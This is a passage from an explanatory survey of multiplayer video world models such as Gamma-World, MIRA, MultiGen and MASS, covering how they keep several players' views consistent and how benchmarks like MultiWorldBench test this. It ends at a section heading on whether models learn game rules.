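*Gamma-World* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies two obstacles to extending Solaris beyond two players. Solaris uses a learned label for each player, so a model trained with two labels has none for a third. The computation needed for full attention between all the players also grows quickly as players are added.

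Gamma-World uses rotations instead of labels to tell players apart. Video transformers commonly mark a patch's position by rotating some of its numbers through an angle that depends on where the patch is. When attention compares two patches, the result depends on the difference between their angles. Gamma-World reserves some of these rotations for identifying the player.

The obvious choice would be to number the players and give player 2 twice the angle of player 1, and so on. But players 1 and 3 would then be further apart than players 1 and 2, although nothing in the game makes them less alike. Gamma-World instead places the players at the corners of a regular simplex, a shape in which every corner is equally far from every other. With three corners this is an equilateral triangle, and with four it is a tetrahedron. For V corners, the position of corner v is

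sᵥ = √(V / (V − 1)) · (eᵥ − 1/V)

Here eᵥ is a list of V numbers with a 1 in place v and 0 everywhere else, and the formula subtracts 1/V from every entry. For three players, the square root is √1.5, or about 1.225, and the corners are

- s₁ = 1.225 × (⅔, −⅓, −⅓) = (0.816, −0.408, −0.408)
- s₂ = (−0.408, 0.816, −0.408)
- s₃ = (−0.408, −0.408, 0.816)

The squared length of s₁ is 0.667 + 0.167 + 0.167 = 1, so each corner lies at distance 1 from the centre. The difference between s₁ and s₂ is (1.225, −1.225, 0), with squared length 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. The differences for the other two pairs contain the same three numbers in a different order, so all three distances are √3, or about 1.73. This agrees with the paper's general formula for the squared distance, 2V/(V − 1). The model then multiplies these coordinates by a constant and uses them as rotation angles.

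Gamma-World has four corners but is trained with only two players. At each training step, the software assigns the players to two corners chosen at random. The network is therefore trained on all four corners, though never on more than two at once, and can't learn to expect "player 1" always to be in the same corner. Developers can then run four players by filling all four corners, without further training.

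Liu and colleagues offer example videos, but no separate scores, as evidence that their model extends from two players to four. The number of corners is chosen before training, so adding a fifth player would require a larger set of corners and a new training run. The model's rotations allow up to 17 corners, and Liu and colleagues suggest that very large numbers of players may need to be arranged in groups.

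### What another player costs

Full, or dense, attention compares every patch in every view with every other patch. With P players and L patches each, every latent requires (PL)² comparisons, so doubling the number of players quadruples the number of comparisons.

Gamma-World blocks direct attention between players and adds a few hub tokens, which are extra entries in the sequence that belong to no player and never appear in the picture. Each player's patches draw on their own view and the hub, and the hub draws on everyone. News that Anna has switched on the lamp therefore reaches Ben's view in two steps, through the hub. With K hub tokens per latent, the number of comparisons is

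PL(L + K) + K(PL + K)

Gamma-World uses eight hub tokens. The table assumes 600 patches per view.

| Players | Dense attention | Hub attention | Dense ÷ hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.44 million | 0.74 million | 1.9 |
| 4 | 5.76 million | 1.48 million | 3.9 |
| 8 | 23.04 million | 2.96 million | 7.8 |

Doubling the number of players almost exactly doubles the hub's computation. That increase still matters, because each added view brings a full set of patches that the rest of the network must process before the next frame is due. The streaming version of Gamma-World produces 24 frames per second.

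The saving depends on whether eight tokens can carry everything the players need to learn about one another. When Liu and colleagues replaced dense attention with the hub, FVD improved slightly, from 228.5 to 223.4, and FID worsened slightly, from 29.6 to 30.2. One hub token did worse than eight, and 128 did only a little better. These results suggest that two players need to exchange fairly little information at any moment, though eight players in one fight might need to exchange much more.

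### MIRA: four tiled views

MIRA also predicts all its views together, stacking the four players' latents vertically in a single grid. Unlike in Multiverse, each view keeps its own positions, so attention can relate a patch in one view to a patch in another.

MIRA keeps the computation for dense attention between four players manageable by handling space and time separately and by compressing each view heavily. One layer relates all the patches of a single moment, across all four views. The next relates each patch only to earlier patches at the same position. At 288 by 512 pixels, the size used in many of the team's experiments, the encoder reduces a view to 144 patches, so four views have 576. Doubling the number of players would still quadruple the comparisons between patches of the same moment, but the starting number is small.

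The model uses all four players' actions to generate every part of every view, so it has to learn which key presses affect which view. The actions always enter in the same order as the views. This lets the model match each set of controls to the right car, but it also fixes the number of players at four.

During training, the software sometimes replaces a player's actions with a marker that means "absent". MIRA then has to predict that car's behavior from the scene alone. As a result, one person can play a full match while MIRA drives the other three cars.

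The recordings cover 10,000 hours of match time, or about 40,000 hours of individual views, from 82,983 matches. Each match ran on four machines over a local network, and the team discarded any match in which a machine had a fault. Four copies of the same bot, Nexto, drove the cars, so the data contains a great deal of interaction but only one style of play.

Hu and colleagues also tested how to divide a fixed training budget between single-player and multiplayer recordings. A multiplayer step processes four views, so the same budget allows about a quarter as many steps. With a budget of 1.6 million views, a model trained only on multiplayer recordings collapsed. Training on single views first and then on all four recovered most of the quality, and a modest share of single-player training worked best. A model trained only on single-player recordings still produced slightly better images for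 one view. At twice the budget, training on multiplayer recordings from the start worked, with an FID of 9.9, and making a quarter of the training single-player improved this to 9.4.

At an equal budget, multiplayer models don't produce substantially better pictures than single-player ones, despite the general claim in the paper's introduction that they substantially outperform them. The benefit is clearer in keeping track of cars that leave a player's picture. Single-player versions lose these cars, but the multiplayer version usually keeps them because another player's view still contains them, and they return where that view places them. The model can also use the other views to repair a damaged one. When a player did something the bots never do, such as sitting still inside the goal, that player's picture sometimes dissolved into noise, but the model soon made it consistent with the other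 three again.

Each player's view serves as memory for the others. Rocket League suits this arrangement because the cars keep converging on one ball in a closed arena. In Minecraft, two players can walk in opposite directions until neither player's view contains anything useful to the other.

### MultiGen: a map and a list of players

An explicit record doesn't depend on anybody looking. Po, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MultiGen*, built one for the shooter Doom. It consists of a flat map of the walls, seen from above, and the position and direction of each player. The system generates each frame in four steps:

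1. For each player, software traces lines across the map from the player's position to the nearest walls and measures the distances.
2. A diffusion model generates the player's next frame from these distances, the recent frames, the player's action and information about any other players in view.
3. A small transformer predicts how far the player has moved and turned.
4. The system writes the new position into the shared record, where all the other players' models can read it.

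Each player has a separate copy of the models, which runs at about 20 frames per second on one Nvidia A100 card. Adding a player requires another card but doesn't slow the others down. The system removes a player's position from the record when they die and adds a new one when they return. Po and colleagues show consistent views for three players.

The models can learn from recordings of one player's view, as long as each recording includes the map and everyone's positions, because this shared record coordinates the players' views. Users can also design levels by drawing walls on the map before play begins, and the model generates the view from inside them.

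To test the shared record, the team compared MultiGen with a model that generated two players' views together as a split screen. They asked a VLM judge whether the opponent was visible in each generated frame and in the matching frame from the real game. The judge's two answers matched 75% of the time for MultiGen and 65% for the split-screen model. But MultiGen can still leave a player out of the picture when the record has their position right. It showed the opponent in only 65% of the frames that should have included them, compared with 45% for the split-screen model.

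Anything missing from the map, such as wall textures and small objects, can also change between visits, even though the walls stay in place. Small errors in the predicted positions add up, and because all users read the same record, they all get the same wrong position.

### Agora-1: a learned state and a separate renderer

In MultiGen, the model that moves the players relies partly on the network that draws the picture. Odyssey's Agora-1 separates the two completely. One model learns how the state of the game GoldenEye changes when players act, using the game's internal records. A diffusion transformer then draws each player's view directly from that state, whereas most such models start from a prompt or an opening image. Up to four people can play a deathmatch in this world.

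Developers can edit the state directly, and Cameron says this lets Agora-1 generate entirely new levels while keeping the original gameplay. Odyssey's announcement includes demonstrations but no measurements, so it is hard to judge how faithful the learned rules are.

### MASS: 1,024 players in one state

*MASS* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea furthest, with a system modelled on online game servers. Such a server holds the single official version of the game, and each player's computer draws its own view from copies of it. The team calls this version authoritative because everyone adopts it, whether or not it is correct.

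The main test is a multiplayer version of Snake, in which each player steers a snake that grows by eating. A hand-written file, called a schema, lists what the state contains. The largest world has 5,121 records: one for the clock, 1,024 for the snakes and 4,096 for the regions where food can lie. A snake's record holds the cells its body covers, its direction and whether it is alive.

At every step, a small transformer predicts the next version of each record. Its input is the current record, the player's action and the contents of the surrounding 9 by 9 cells, including what any neighbouring snakes are about to do. It also receives the positions of new food, which come from the recorded game because the model doesn't predict them. The schema prevents badly formed output, such as a snake outside the grid, but it contains no rules for eating, growing or crashing, so the model has to learn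 these from recorded games. A second network then draws what each camera should show.

The world advances once per step, however many people are watching. Drawing 1,024 views took about 840 milliseconds on one Nvidia H100 card, compared with 190 for a single view. The record also covers the whole world, so the model updates snakes that no camera shows, whereas PlayGen2 updates only the region around its player.

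Cai and colleagues ran a world with 1,024 simulated players for 10,000 steps, or a little over eight minutes at 20 steps per second. The result shows that the state stayed well formed, but not that it stayed correct. In a separate comparison with the real game, a VLM judge scored the predicted Snake states at 100 out of 100 after one step, 91 after 100 steps, 34 after 300 and 1 after 600. Part of this decline would occur even with nearly perfect rules. If a snake dies one step too early in the prediction, it no longer blocks the others, and the predicted game diverges from the real one.

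The team also compared MASS with MultiWorld, an existing joint model they retrained on the same two-player games. The table includes a version of MASS that stores its shared state as a grid of cells instead of separate records. Disagreement between views runs from 0 (none) to 1. The score for correct contents measures how well software can recover the true positions of snakes and food from the pictures.

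| Model | Disagreement between views | Correct contents |
|---|---|---|
| MASS | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| MASS with a grid | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| MultiWorld | 0.98 | 0.07 |

MASS had an advantage over MultiWorld because it learned from the game's full records, while MultiWorld learned from pictures. The grid version is more informative because its two views agreed almost perfectly with each other but showed the world incorrectly. Cai and colleagues think the grid failed because it doesn't track which object is which as objects move between cells. So a shared state guarantees that the views agree, but not that they are accurate, and its format can determine whether the model learns the game at all.

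A small, explicit state also helps when the network connection fails. If updates from the server stop, a player's computer can run the same model from the last version it received. The computer has the player's own key presses but must assume that nobody else is pressing anything. In tests, the player's own snake stayed in exactly the right place for all eight missed updates. Agreement about everything else in view fell from 82% after one missed update to 43% after eight. When the model received everyone's actions, agreement stayed at 100%, so the errors came from the missing inputs.

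### CoCode-World: shared shapes, joint appearance

A shared state doesn't specify every visual detail. If it records that a woman is standing by a car but doesn't mention her clothes, separate renderers may give her a red coat on one screen and a blue one on the other. *CoCode-World* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two designs to prevent this. The system renders a rough, untextured 3D scene from both players' cameras, which fixes where everything is. A large video model then generates both finished views side by side, so that its attention mechanism can match the clothes across them.

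CoCode-World's training data consisted of 7,846 pairs of clips from the game Grand Theft Auto V, each clip about five seconds long. A vision-language model rated how well a character's identity matched between the two views, from 0 to 5. CoCode-World scored 3.85, and SolarRenderer, which generates each view separately, scored 3.70. The difference is small, and the systems also differ in other ways.

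CoCode-World is a renderer rather than a complete world model, because its network doesn't learn what an action does. The game engine supplies all the movement, and the network generates a whole clip at once from movements that have already happened.

### Forgetting or choosing what to remember

| System | What connects the views | Learns from | Players shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiverse | Frames stacked in one picture | Video and actions | 2 |
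| Solaris | Attention between all patches | Video and actions | 2 |
| Gamma-World | Hub tokens | Video and actions | 4, after training on 2 |
| MIRA | Attention across tiled views | Video and actions | 4 |
| MultiGen | Map and player positions | Video, actions, map and positions | 3 |
| Agora-1 | Learned game state | The game's internal state | 4 |
| MASS | One record per object | The game's full state | 1,024, simulated |
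| CoCode-World | Rough 3D scene and joint generation | Video, map and object positions | 2 |

Cameron criticizes joint prediction because the computation Solaris needs grows faster than the number of players, and because both Multiverse and Solaris have trouble staying consistent when players lose sight of one another. Gamma-World largely addresses the first criticism. Explicit state still has one practical advantage, because each view can run on its own machine and exchange only a small record, while views in a joint model must exchange information inside the network for every frame.

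The criticism about objects going out of sight is stronger. Suppose Anna switches on the lamp and both she and Ben go into the kitchen for a minute. Solaris's input covers only the last 1.2 seconds, MIRA's the last two and Gamma-World's about the last four, so when Anna and Ben come back, nothing in the input shows that the lamp should be on. The two views may well match, because the model generates them together, but both could show the lamp off. With an explicit state, the lamp stays on as long as its entry is set to on.

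MultiGen's record has entries only for walls and players, so it would lose a lamp. As with PlayGen2, developers choose what the record contains and take the training records from a game engine, and a real living room has no engine to supply them. Joint prediction needs only synchronised video and each participant's actions, which people can record outside games. For example, Liu and colleagues applied Gamma-World to recordings of a real two-armed robot by treating each arm as a player.

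Cameron replies that the simplicity of Agora-1's state is not a fundamental limit, and expects later systems to generalise across rules and kinds of state. Odyssey also wants to bring shared worlds to general-purpose models without making those models less open-ended, using learned systems instead of hand-written coordination. By setting that aim, Odyssey largely concedes the objection, since a format chosen for GoldenEye's deathmatches cannot represent most of what a general model can generate.

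One possible solution is a shared state whose format the model learns. Cai and colleagues tested a simple version, in which a single learned latent produced both players' views of Snake. The views disagreed almost completely. This is weak evidence against the idea because the model was small and trained only briefly, but it shows that sharing a latent is not enough to make two views match.

Joint models could also use the retrieval methods described earlier, so that Ben's view could draw on frames stored from Anna's. This would preserve the blue door without anyone having to list doors in a schema. But showing the lamp correctly would be as difficult as it is with one user, because the store would contain frames of it both on and off.

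## How do researchers test whether several users are in the same world?

Testing whether several users are in the same world requires comparing their videos, because each video can look right on its own. Suppose Anna switches on a lamp, and her screen shows a sharp, realistic living room with the lamp lit, while Ben's screen shows an equally good picture of the same room with the lamp off. Neither a person watching only one of the videos nor a measure that scores each video separately would detect the error.

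A shared world has to meet four requirements:

- **Control isolation:** each user's input moves only that user's view.
- **Synchronization:** a change that one user makes appears to everyone who is looking at that place.
- **Persistence:** the change is still there after everyone has looked away and back.
- **One outcome for conflicting actions:** if Anna puts a red vase on the table at the moment Ben puts a white one in the same spot, both must see the same result. Programmers call this situation a race condition.

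Early tests measured overall agreement between views. *IC-World* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared two generated videos of one scene, with no user actions. Software reconstructed the scene in 3D from each video, aligned the two reconstructions and measured the distance between them. On one version of this score, which runs from 0 to 1, all seven systems fell between 0.67 and 0.70. Wu and colleagues explain that most inconsistencies are confined to a small region, while the score averages over the whole scene. Tests for multiplayer models usually check particular objects and events, because a single object, such as a lamp, is only a small part of a room.

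### Solaris's five tests

Savva and colleagues tested Solaris on short episodes that pairs of bots played in the real Minecraft. These types of episode were not in the training data. Solaris receives the opening frames and the bots' actions, and generates both bots' views. A vision-language model then answers a question about selected frames, and Solaris passes if the answer matches what should have happened.

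| Test | What the players do | Question for the judge | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | One walks or turns while the other stands still | Which way did the other player move on screen, or where on screen are they? | Depends on the action |
| Grounding | One turns away and back while the other watches | Is another player visible? | No while turned away, yes afterwards |
| Memory | Both turn away, pause and turn back | The same, for each player | No while turned away, yes afterwards |
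| Building | One builds a simple shape while the other watches | Is there a structure about six blocks away? | Yes |
| Consistency | Both turn 90 degrees, to the same side or to opposite sides | Do the two screenshots show the same scenery? | Yes for the same side, no for opposite sides |

An episode counts as correct only if every answer about it is correct. On footage from the real game, the judge got between 93% and 100% of episodes right, so its mistakes explain little of the models' poor results. The next table gives the percentage of correct episodes, and its last column shows what a judge would score by choosing among the permitted answers at random.

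| Test | Solaris | Stacked frames, as in Multiverse | Solaris without single-player training | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | 68.2 | 77.1 | 69.3 | 25 at most |
| Grounding | 62.5 | 53.1 | 29.2 | 25 |
| Memory | 37.5 | 37.5 | 18.8 | 6 |
| Building | 20.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50 |
| Consistency | 71.4 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 50 |

On the consistency test, a model whose two views never match would get every opposite-side episode right and every same-side episode wrong. If the two kinds are equally common, it would score about 50%, the same as random guessing. Both comparison models score at that level, so the test gives no evidence that their views agree. On the building test, a model in which nothing ever gets built would score 0%. Solaris's 20.8% on that test means that the watching player saw a structure in about one episode in five.

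The simpler stacked design scored higher than Solaris on movement and tied with it on memory, but its movement score doesn't reflect the uncommanded actions mentioned earlier.

A version of Solaris that differed in one detail of the last training stage scored higher on three of the tests, reaching 78.6% on movement, 72.9% on grounding and 49.0% on memory. Savva and colleagues chose the other version, which produces much better pictures, with an FID of 38.5 on the movement test compared with 60.3 (lower is better). It also did better on building.

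Solaris's memory score is much lower than its grounding score, but stricter marking could explain the whole difference. The grounding test requires one player to see the right thing before and after turning back, while the memory test requires both players to do so. If each player succeeded 62.5% of the time, independently of the other, both would succeed in 39% of episodes (0.625²), which is close to Solaris's memory score of 37.5%.

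The grounding, memory and building scores are all consistent with 32 episodes per test. If that number is right, Solaris's lead on grounding is three episodes. The published margins of error don't include the uncertainty from having so few episodes, because they come from running the judge three times on the same videos.

The questions are also lenient. After the players turn back, the judge checks only that someone is visible, so a model still passes if a player reappears in the wrong place. A model passes the building test if any structure appears at about the right distance, even if it has the wrong shape.

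### Gamma-World's better pictures

Liu and colleagues compared Gamma-World with Solaris on the same five types of episode, but reported FID and FVD (lower is better) instead of the judge's answers.

| Test | Solaris FID | Gamma-World FID | Solaris FVD | Gamma-World FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | 36.3 | 21.2 | 311.1 | 191.5 |
| Grounding | 36.1 | 24.0 | 301.9 | 199.3 |
| Memory | 51.7 | 24.8 | 333.8 | 184.1 |
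| Building | 71.0 | 32.1 | 448.6 | 264.5 |
| Consistency | 94.8 | 46.9 | 443.1 | 280.0 |

Gamma-World's images are clearly closer to the real game's. Its design may explain only part of this, because it also started from a different video generator and trained on the team's own Minecraft recordings.

FID and FVD can't show whether two players are in the same world if they are calculated separately for each player's view. Suppose someone shuffled all of Ben's generated videos between episodes, so that each of Anna's videos was paired with one from a different world. Both scores would stay exactly the same, because the collection of videos would not have changed. Savva and colleagues' results show that FID can also disagree with the judge's score. The stacked design had by far the worst FID on the movement test, at 68.9, but the best score from the judge.

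### MultiWorldBench's 495 cases

MultiWorldBench, from October 2026, tests the four requirements separately. Xu and colleagues built 495 cases in Minecraft, grouped into seven suites, to score ten capabilities.

| Suite | Cases | What happens | Capabilities scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched navigation | 180 | One player repeats a command while the other stands idle, does the same or does something else | Control isolation, coordination fairness |
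| Cross-view motion | 20 | One player steps sideways in view of the other | Cross-view motion |
| Shared-state interaction | 120 | One or both players place or destroy a block | State synchronization |
| Shared-state persistence | 50 | One player changes a block, and the other later returns to the place | State persistence |
| Building reveal | 75 | One player removes an obstacle hiding a building that the other can already see | Structural consistency, spatial reasoning |
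| Concurrent placement | 30 | Both players place different blocks in the same spot at once | Race-condition consistency |
| Delayed revisit | 20 | One player sees a building and turns away; after a wait, the other turns towards it | Style consistency, identity consistency |

The cases also vary in whether both players, only one, or neither can see the other at the start. Cases where neither can see the other should be harder because the players' views contain less shared evidence. Xu and colleagues label each case so that others can check whether this is true, but their published averages combine all three conditions.

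### Three scores worked by hand

To score control isolation, software recovers the path of a player's camera from the video. It compares the path when the partner is idle with the path when the partner is active, then divides the average distance between the two by the length of the idle-partner path. Suppose Anna walks forward four units while Ben stands still. When she repeats the command while Ben turns, her path is off by one unit on average. The error is 1/4, so her score is 75 out of 100. The software does the same for turning, for both players and for every partner condition, and the lowest score becomes the score for the case.

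For state synchronization, a VLM judge answers yes (1) or no (0) to each question:

S(place) = (success + count + location + material) / 4

S(destroy) = (success + count + location) / 3

The judge checks whether the action succeeded, whether both views show the expected number of changed blocks, whether the change is at the marked spot and, for placement, whether both views show the intended material. It answers each question at frames 60, 70 and 80, and the majority answer counts. Suppose Anna places a gold block while Ben watches. On Ben's screen, the block appears late and looks like diamond until frame 80.

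| Question | Frame 60 | Frame 70 | Frame 80 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Count | No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Location | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Material | No | No | Yes | 0 |

The score is 3/4, or 75 out of 100, even though Anna and Ben saw different things for most of the test.

The formula for race conditions is stricter:

S(race) = 100 if v₆₀a₆₀u₆₀ + v₈₀a₈₀u₈₀ + v₁₀₀a₁₀₀u₁₀₀ ≥ 2, and 0 otherwise

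The subscripts are frame numbers. In each frame, v is 1 if both players can see the spot, a is 1 if both views show the same number and material of blocks, and u is 1 if the result is valid, meaning one or two blocks of the materials the players used. Suppose Anna places gold and Ben places diamond. At frame 60, each sees their own block, so a is 0 and the product of the three values is 0. At frames 80 and 100, both see gold, so the sum is 2 and the case scores 100. The score would be the same if both saw diamond. If Ben had looked away by frame 100, the sum would be 1 and the score 0.

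Because some scores give partial credit and others don't, a 37 for synchronization and a 17 for race conditions are not directly comparable.

### What MultiWorldBench found

Xu and colleagues tested Solaris, Gamma-World and a single-player variant of Solaris. They also ran the same cases in the real game as a reference.

| Capability | Real game | Gamma-World | Solaris | Single-player variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
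| Control isolation | 93.89 | 48.35 | 40.79 | 41.01 |
| Coordination fairness | 96.20 | 65.76 | 40.07 | 42.55 |
| Cross-view motion | 100.00 | 44.40 | 75.00 | 0.00 |
| State synchronization | 86.67 | 36.67 | 32.50 | 8.33 |
| State persistence | 86.00 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Structural consistency | 89.33 | 1.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Spatial reasoning | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Race-condition consistency | 83.33 | 3.33 | 16.67 | 0.00 |
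| Style consistency | 81.52 | 6.07 | 1.77 | 2.74 |
| Identity consistency | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Average** | **91.69** | **21.39** | **20.88** | **10.06** |

The two multiplayer models are practically tied. About three-quarters of each model's total comes from the first three rows, which measure movement. On the other seven capabilities, Gamma-World averages 7.9 and Solaris 7.6.

Generating the views together helps them agree about what is happening now. Both multiplayer models, Gamma-World and Solaris, score far above the single-player variant on cross-view motion and synchronization. In the race-condition test, the variant placed each player's own block in that player's view. The multiplayer models lose this advantage on persistence, which tests whether a change lasts. Gamma-World passed the equivalent of four cases out of 50, the single-player variant three and Solaris one,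 and these differences are too small to rank the three models reliably.

The real game's scores give an idea of the measurement error. Minecraft keeps a single record of its blocks, so its two views can't really differ on whether a block is there. Its synchronization score of 86.67 must therefore reflect problems with the test, such as a judge that misreads a picture, a marker that is hard to see or a scripted action that fails. These problems lowered the real game's score by about 13 points, whereas Gamma-World scored 50 points below the real game.

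Control isolation scores are harder to interpret. The single-player variant's description suggests that it generates each view separately. If so, one player's keys can't affect the other's view, and the variant should lose almost no points for leakage. But it scored 41.01, slightly above Solaris. Models probably lose many of the points because they respond differently each time they receive the same command. Xu and colleagues exclude the least repeatable cases but don't subtract the remaining variation from the score.

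Scores of zero are also hard to interpret, because a model can fail a harder test by failing a basic action that the test depends on. In the persistence test, the change has to appear in the first player's view and still be there when the second player returns. A model that places blocks correctly in only 10% of cases could not score above 10, even with a perfect memory. In the spatial reasoning test, the player first has to remove the obstacle and reveal the correct building. Xu and colleagues observed blocks floating in the air, blocks placed in the wrong spot and a placement command that destroyed a block. A score of 0 for spatial reasoning therefore doesn't show how well a model would judge the building's position if the earlier steps had worked. SceneMemBench avoids this problem in the version of its tests that starts from a correct recording.

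Solaris fails on delayed revisits because its input covers only the last 24 frames (1.2 seconds). The building stays out of both views for 70 frames (3.5 seconds), so the input no longer contains it when the second player turns round. Gamma-World also scored 0, although its input covers roughly the last 93 frames and may still contain the last frames showing the building when that player starts to turn. A longer context alone may therefore not be enough to fix the failure.

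People ranked the systems in the same order. Three people judged each of 300 comparisons. With a tie counted as half a win, the real game won 98.67% of the time, Gamma-World 46.00%, Solaris 32.00% and the single-player variant 23.33%. The correlation between the human and automatic rankings averaged 0.95 across the ten capabilities. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because each ranking contains only four systems and the real game almost always comes first.

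The benchmark covers only two-player Minecraft, and 89% of its scenes are brightly lit. Two of its suites have only 20 cases each, so a single case can change a suite's pass rate by five points.

### ME-World: agreement the input didn't supply

Two views may match only because the model received the same picture of the room for both. *Multi-Agent Egocentric World Model with Fine-Grained Embodied Interaction* (Chung, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation meant to rule this out. The paper's model, ME-World, generates what two people see while they handle objects together. Its inputs are each person's body and head movements and earlier pictures of the room, which software reprojects to fit each new view.

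To compare the views, software divides each frame into a grid of 32 by 32 patches. Using depth and camera positions from the original footage, it finds pairs of patches that show the same point in the room. A pretrained network describes each patch as a list of numbers, and the software measures how similar the two lists are. It then averages over different sets of patches for three scores:

- **Environment consistency** uses only patches that the earlier pictures did not cover, so the model had to invent them.
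- **Update consistency** uses patches that were covered but now look different, such as the place where a frying pan used to be.
- **Identity consistency** compares the other person in each view with reference pictures of them. Chung and colleagues use it only on synthetic videos, in which every character looks distinct.

They also rebuilt other multiplayer designs on the same base model, with the same training data and the same body movements as input.

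| Model, on real footage | Environment consistency | Update consistency |
|---|---|---|
| ME-World | 0.468 | 0.466 |
| MetaWorld design | 0.421 | 0.413 |
| MultiWorld design | 0.395 | 0.376 |
| Solaris design | 0.324 | 0.293 |
| Gamma-World design | 0.304 | 0.266 |

LingBot-World generated each person's view separately, with no special training for this task, and scored 0.329 and 0.284. A score of about 0.3 therefore seems to require no coordination between the views, and the Solaris and Gamma-World designs did no better. The three designs that scored higher all receive extra information about the scene. In a real kitchen, with cameras that move as people turn their heads, attention between the two views was evidently not enough to make them show the same room.

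The update score may not isolate real changes very well. The software sets its threshold for a changed patch so that the most different fifth of the background patches in each frame pass it, so some patches count as changed even when nobody has touched anything. This may explain why the update scores follow the environment scores so closely.

### FlockWorld: up to 30 views

With more than two users, a model can appear consistent by drawing too much. If it filled Anna's and Ben's screens with people, each would usually see someone who looks like the other. *FlockWorld* (Koksal, Wang and Ustun, 2026) measured this effect in a simulated flock of 100 birds. Between 2 and 30 of the birds carry a camera, and each of those birds has its own colour so that software can recognise it in the other cameras' views.

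One of their measures, reciprocity, is how often two birds that should see each other each appear in the other's view. Another, displacement error, is how far the two views disagree about the birds' relative positions. Each result has a floor, found by generating every view separately, and a ceiling, found by putting real footage through the same encoder and detector. The table shows two ways of training a model with ten cameras.

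| | Birds detected per frame | Reciprocity | Displacement error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 4.88 | 51.9% | 4.6 |
| Tiled views | 23.14 | 43.5% | 64.1 |
| Diffusion forcing | 4.51 | 22.6% | 14.2 |
| Floor | 7.36 | 20.1% | 67.8 |

The tiled model scores close to the ceiling on reciprocity, but only because it draws more than four times as many coloured birds as it should. Its views are almost as inconsistent about where the birds are as views generated separately. The model trained with diffusion forcing is much better, although its reciprocity is barely above the floor.

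Koksal and colleagues then varied the number of cameras. The comparison is fair only when joint and separate generation draw about the same number of birds. With 10 cameras, the joint model reproduced 27.4% of the birds that should have been visible, compared with 19.0% for separate generation. With 30 cameras, the figures were 26.5% and 19.2%. Generating views together therefore still helps with 30 cameras, but the joint model remains far below the ceiling of about 96%. The model was small and had a limited training budget, and larger ones may do better.

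### Testing models with explicit shared state

MultiWorldBench included no models that keep an explicit record of the world, but the developers of such models have tested several. Cai and colleagues measured both agreement and correctness for MASS in the game Snake. *WorldCast* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic case, the shooter Counter-Strike 2. Each WorldCast player has a separate video generator on a separate machine. Once per second of play, the machines exchange the players' estimated positions and recently generated frames.

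The main measure is the share of visible players that a detector finds within one body width of where they should be. When every model was given the correct positions, WorldCast scored 0.817 and a retrained version of Solaris scored 0.056. This gap is weak evidence about whether shared state is better than joint attention, because WorldCast marks each player's position on the part of the picture where that player should appear, while Solaris received the positions as a separate list. When Ye and colleagues gave a version of WorldCast the positions as a list, it scored only 0.093.

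The difference was much smaller for agreement about the surroundings. Software estimated the distance to each point in two players' views and counted the pixels on which the two estimates agreed. In the second half of ten-second clips, the share of pixels that agreed was 0.207 for WorldCast and 0.179 for Solaris. It was 0.309 for the real game and 0.116 for views from mismatched moments.

Agreement also declines over time. When WorldCast ran whole rounds from only the players' opening frames and positions, the share of matching pixels fell from 0.247 in the first 30 seconds to 0.120 afterwards. The later figure was lower still, at 0.092, when old frames were not shared between machines.

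### What the tests leave out

No published study has yet tested explicit-state and joint models on the same lasting changes in a detailed world. Snake has lasting changes, but its pictures are very simple. The WorldCast tests use more detailed scenes but measure only players and scenery, not whether a broken window stays broken for everyone. Running WorldCast or Agora-1 on something like MultiWorldBench's persistence suite would help, but both would first need training on Minecraft, and Agora-1's state would need entries for blocks.

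Tests with many players have used scripted, simulated or recorded actions. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes Multics, a model that trained on four players' views of Counter-Strike 2 and then generated ten. Its cross-view consistency was 51.54%, compared with 49.12% for the better of two other designs. The survey also describes a dataset of about 4,880 hours of individual players' views from human esports matches, aligned with the players' actions and the game's internal state. Such recordings capture realistic behaviour, but the recorded players can't react to the model's mistakes. If a doorway appears on Ben's screen but not on Anna's, Ben may walk through it when playing live, and the two worlds then diverge further. People have played MIRA and Agora-1 live, but none of the tests described here measured agreement between the views of many live players.

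Researchers have only partly tested the effects of network delay. Cai and colleagues measured what happens when a player's computer misses up to eight updates in Snake. In the WorldCast tests, the machines advanced in lockstep, so each always had the others' latest message. The reported frame rates exclude the time spent waiting. On a home connection, messages would arrive late and at irregular intervals, so two players could act on different versions of the world.

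Fairness over long play is the least developed part of this testing. MultiWorldBench's fairness score compares how two players' cameras respond to the same command in short clips. Its race-condition test accepts either player's block as the winner and doesn't count who wins, so a model could favour the same player in every conflict and still get full marks. WorldCast has run for an hour at a time, but with only one generated view, which the team scored for picture quality. A simple first test would repeat the same conflict several hundred times, swap the players' positions halfway through, and count how often each player wins.

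## Has the model learned the rules or only the appearance?

Matching views show that two players share a world, but not that the world follows the right rules, since both players could see the same ball roll uphill. Accuracy on scenes like those in the training recordings doesn't show that the model has learned the rules either, because it could get those scenes right by copying the most similar recording.

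Researchers can test whether a model has learned the rules by changing the situation in a known way. Suppose every recording shows a ball crossing the screen at between 1 and 4 units per second. A model that has learned that a moving ball keeps its speed will also correctly predict the motion of a ball moving at 6, while one that relies on similar recordings will probably slow the ball to about 4.

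One view is that prediction at scale forces a model to learn the dynamics, because a rule is the most compact way to predict varied data. OpenAI's 2024 report on its video generator Sora is a well-known example of this optimism, and *A Survey* (2025) describes the report as presenting video models as potential simulators of the physical world. The other view is that a model assembles its predictions from similar cases, and more data helps mainly by supplying closer matches. A model would do well on familiar scenes under either view, so only tests on unfamiliar scenes can show which is right.

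### Simulated balls

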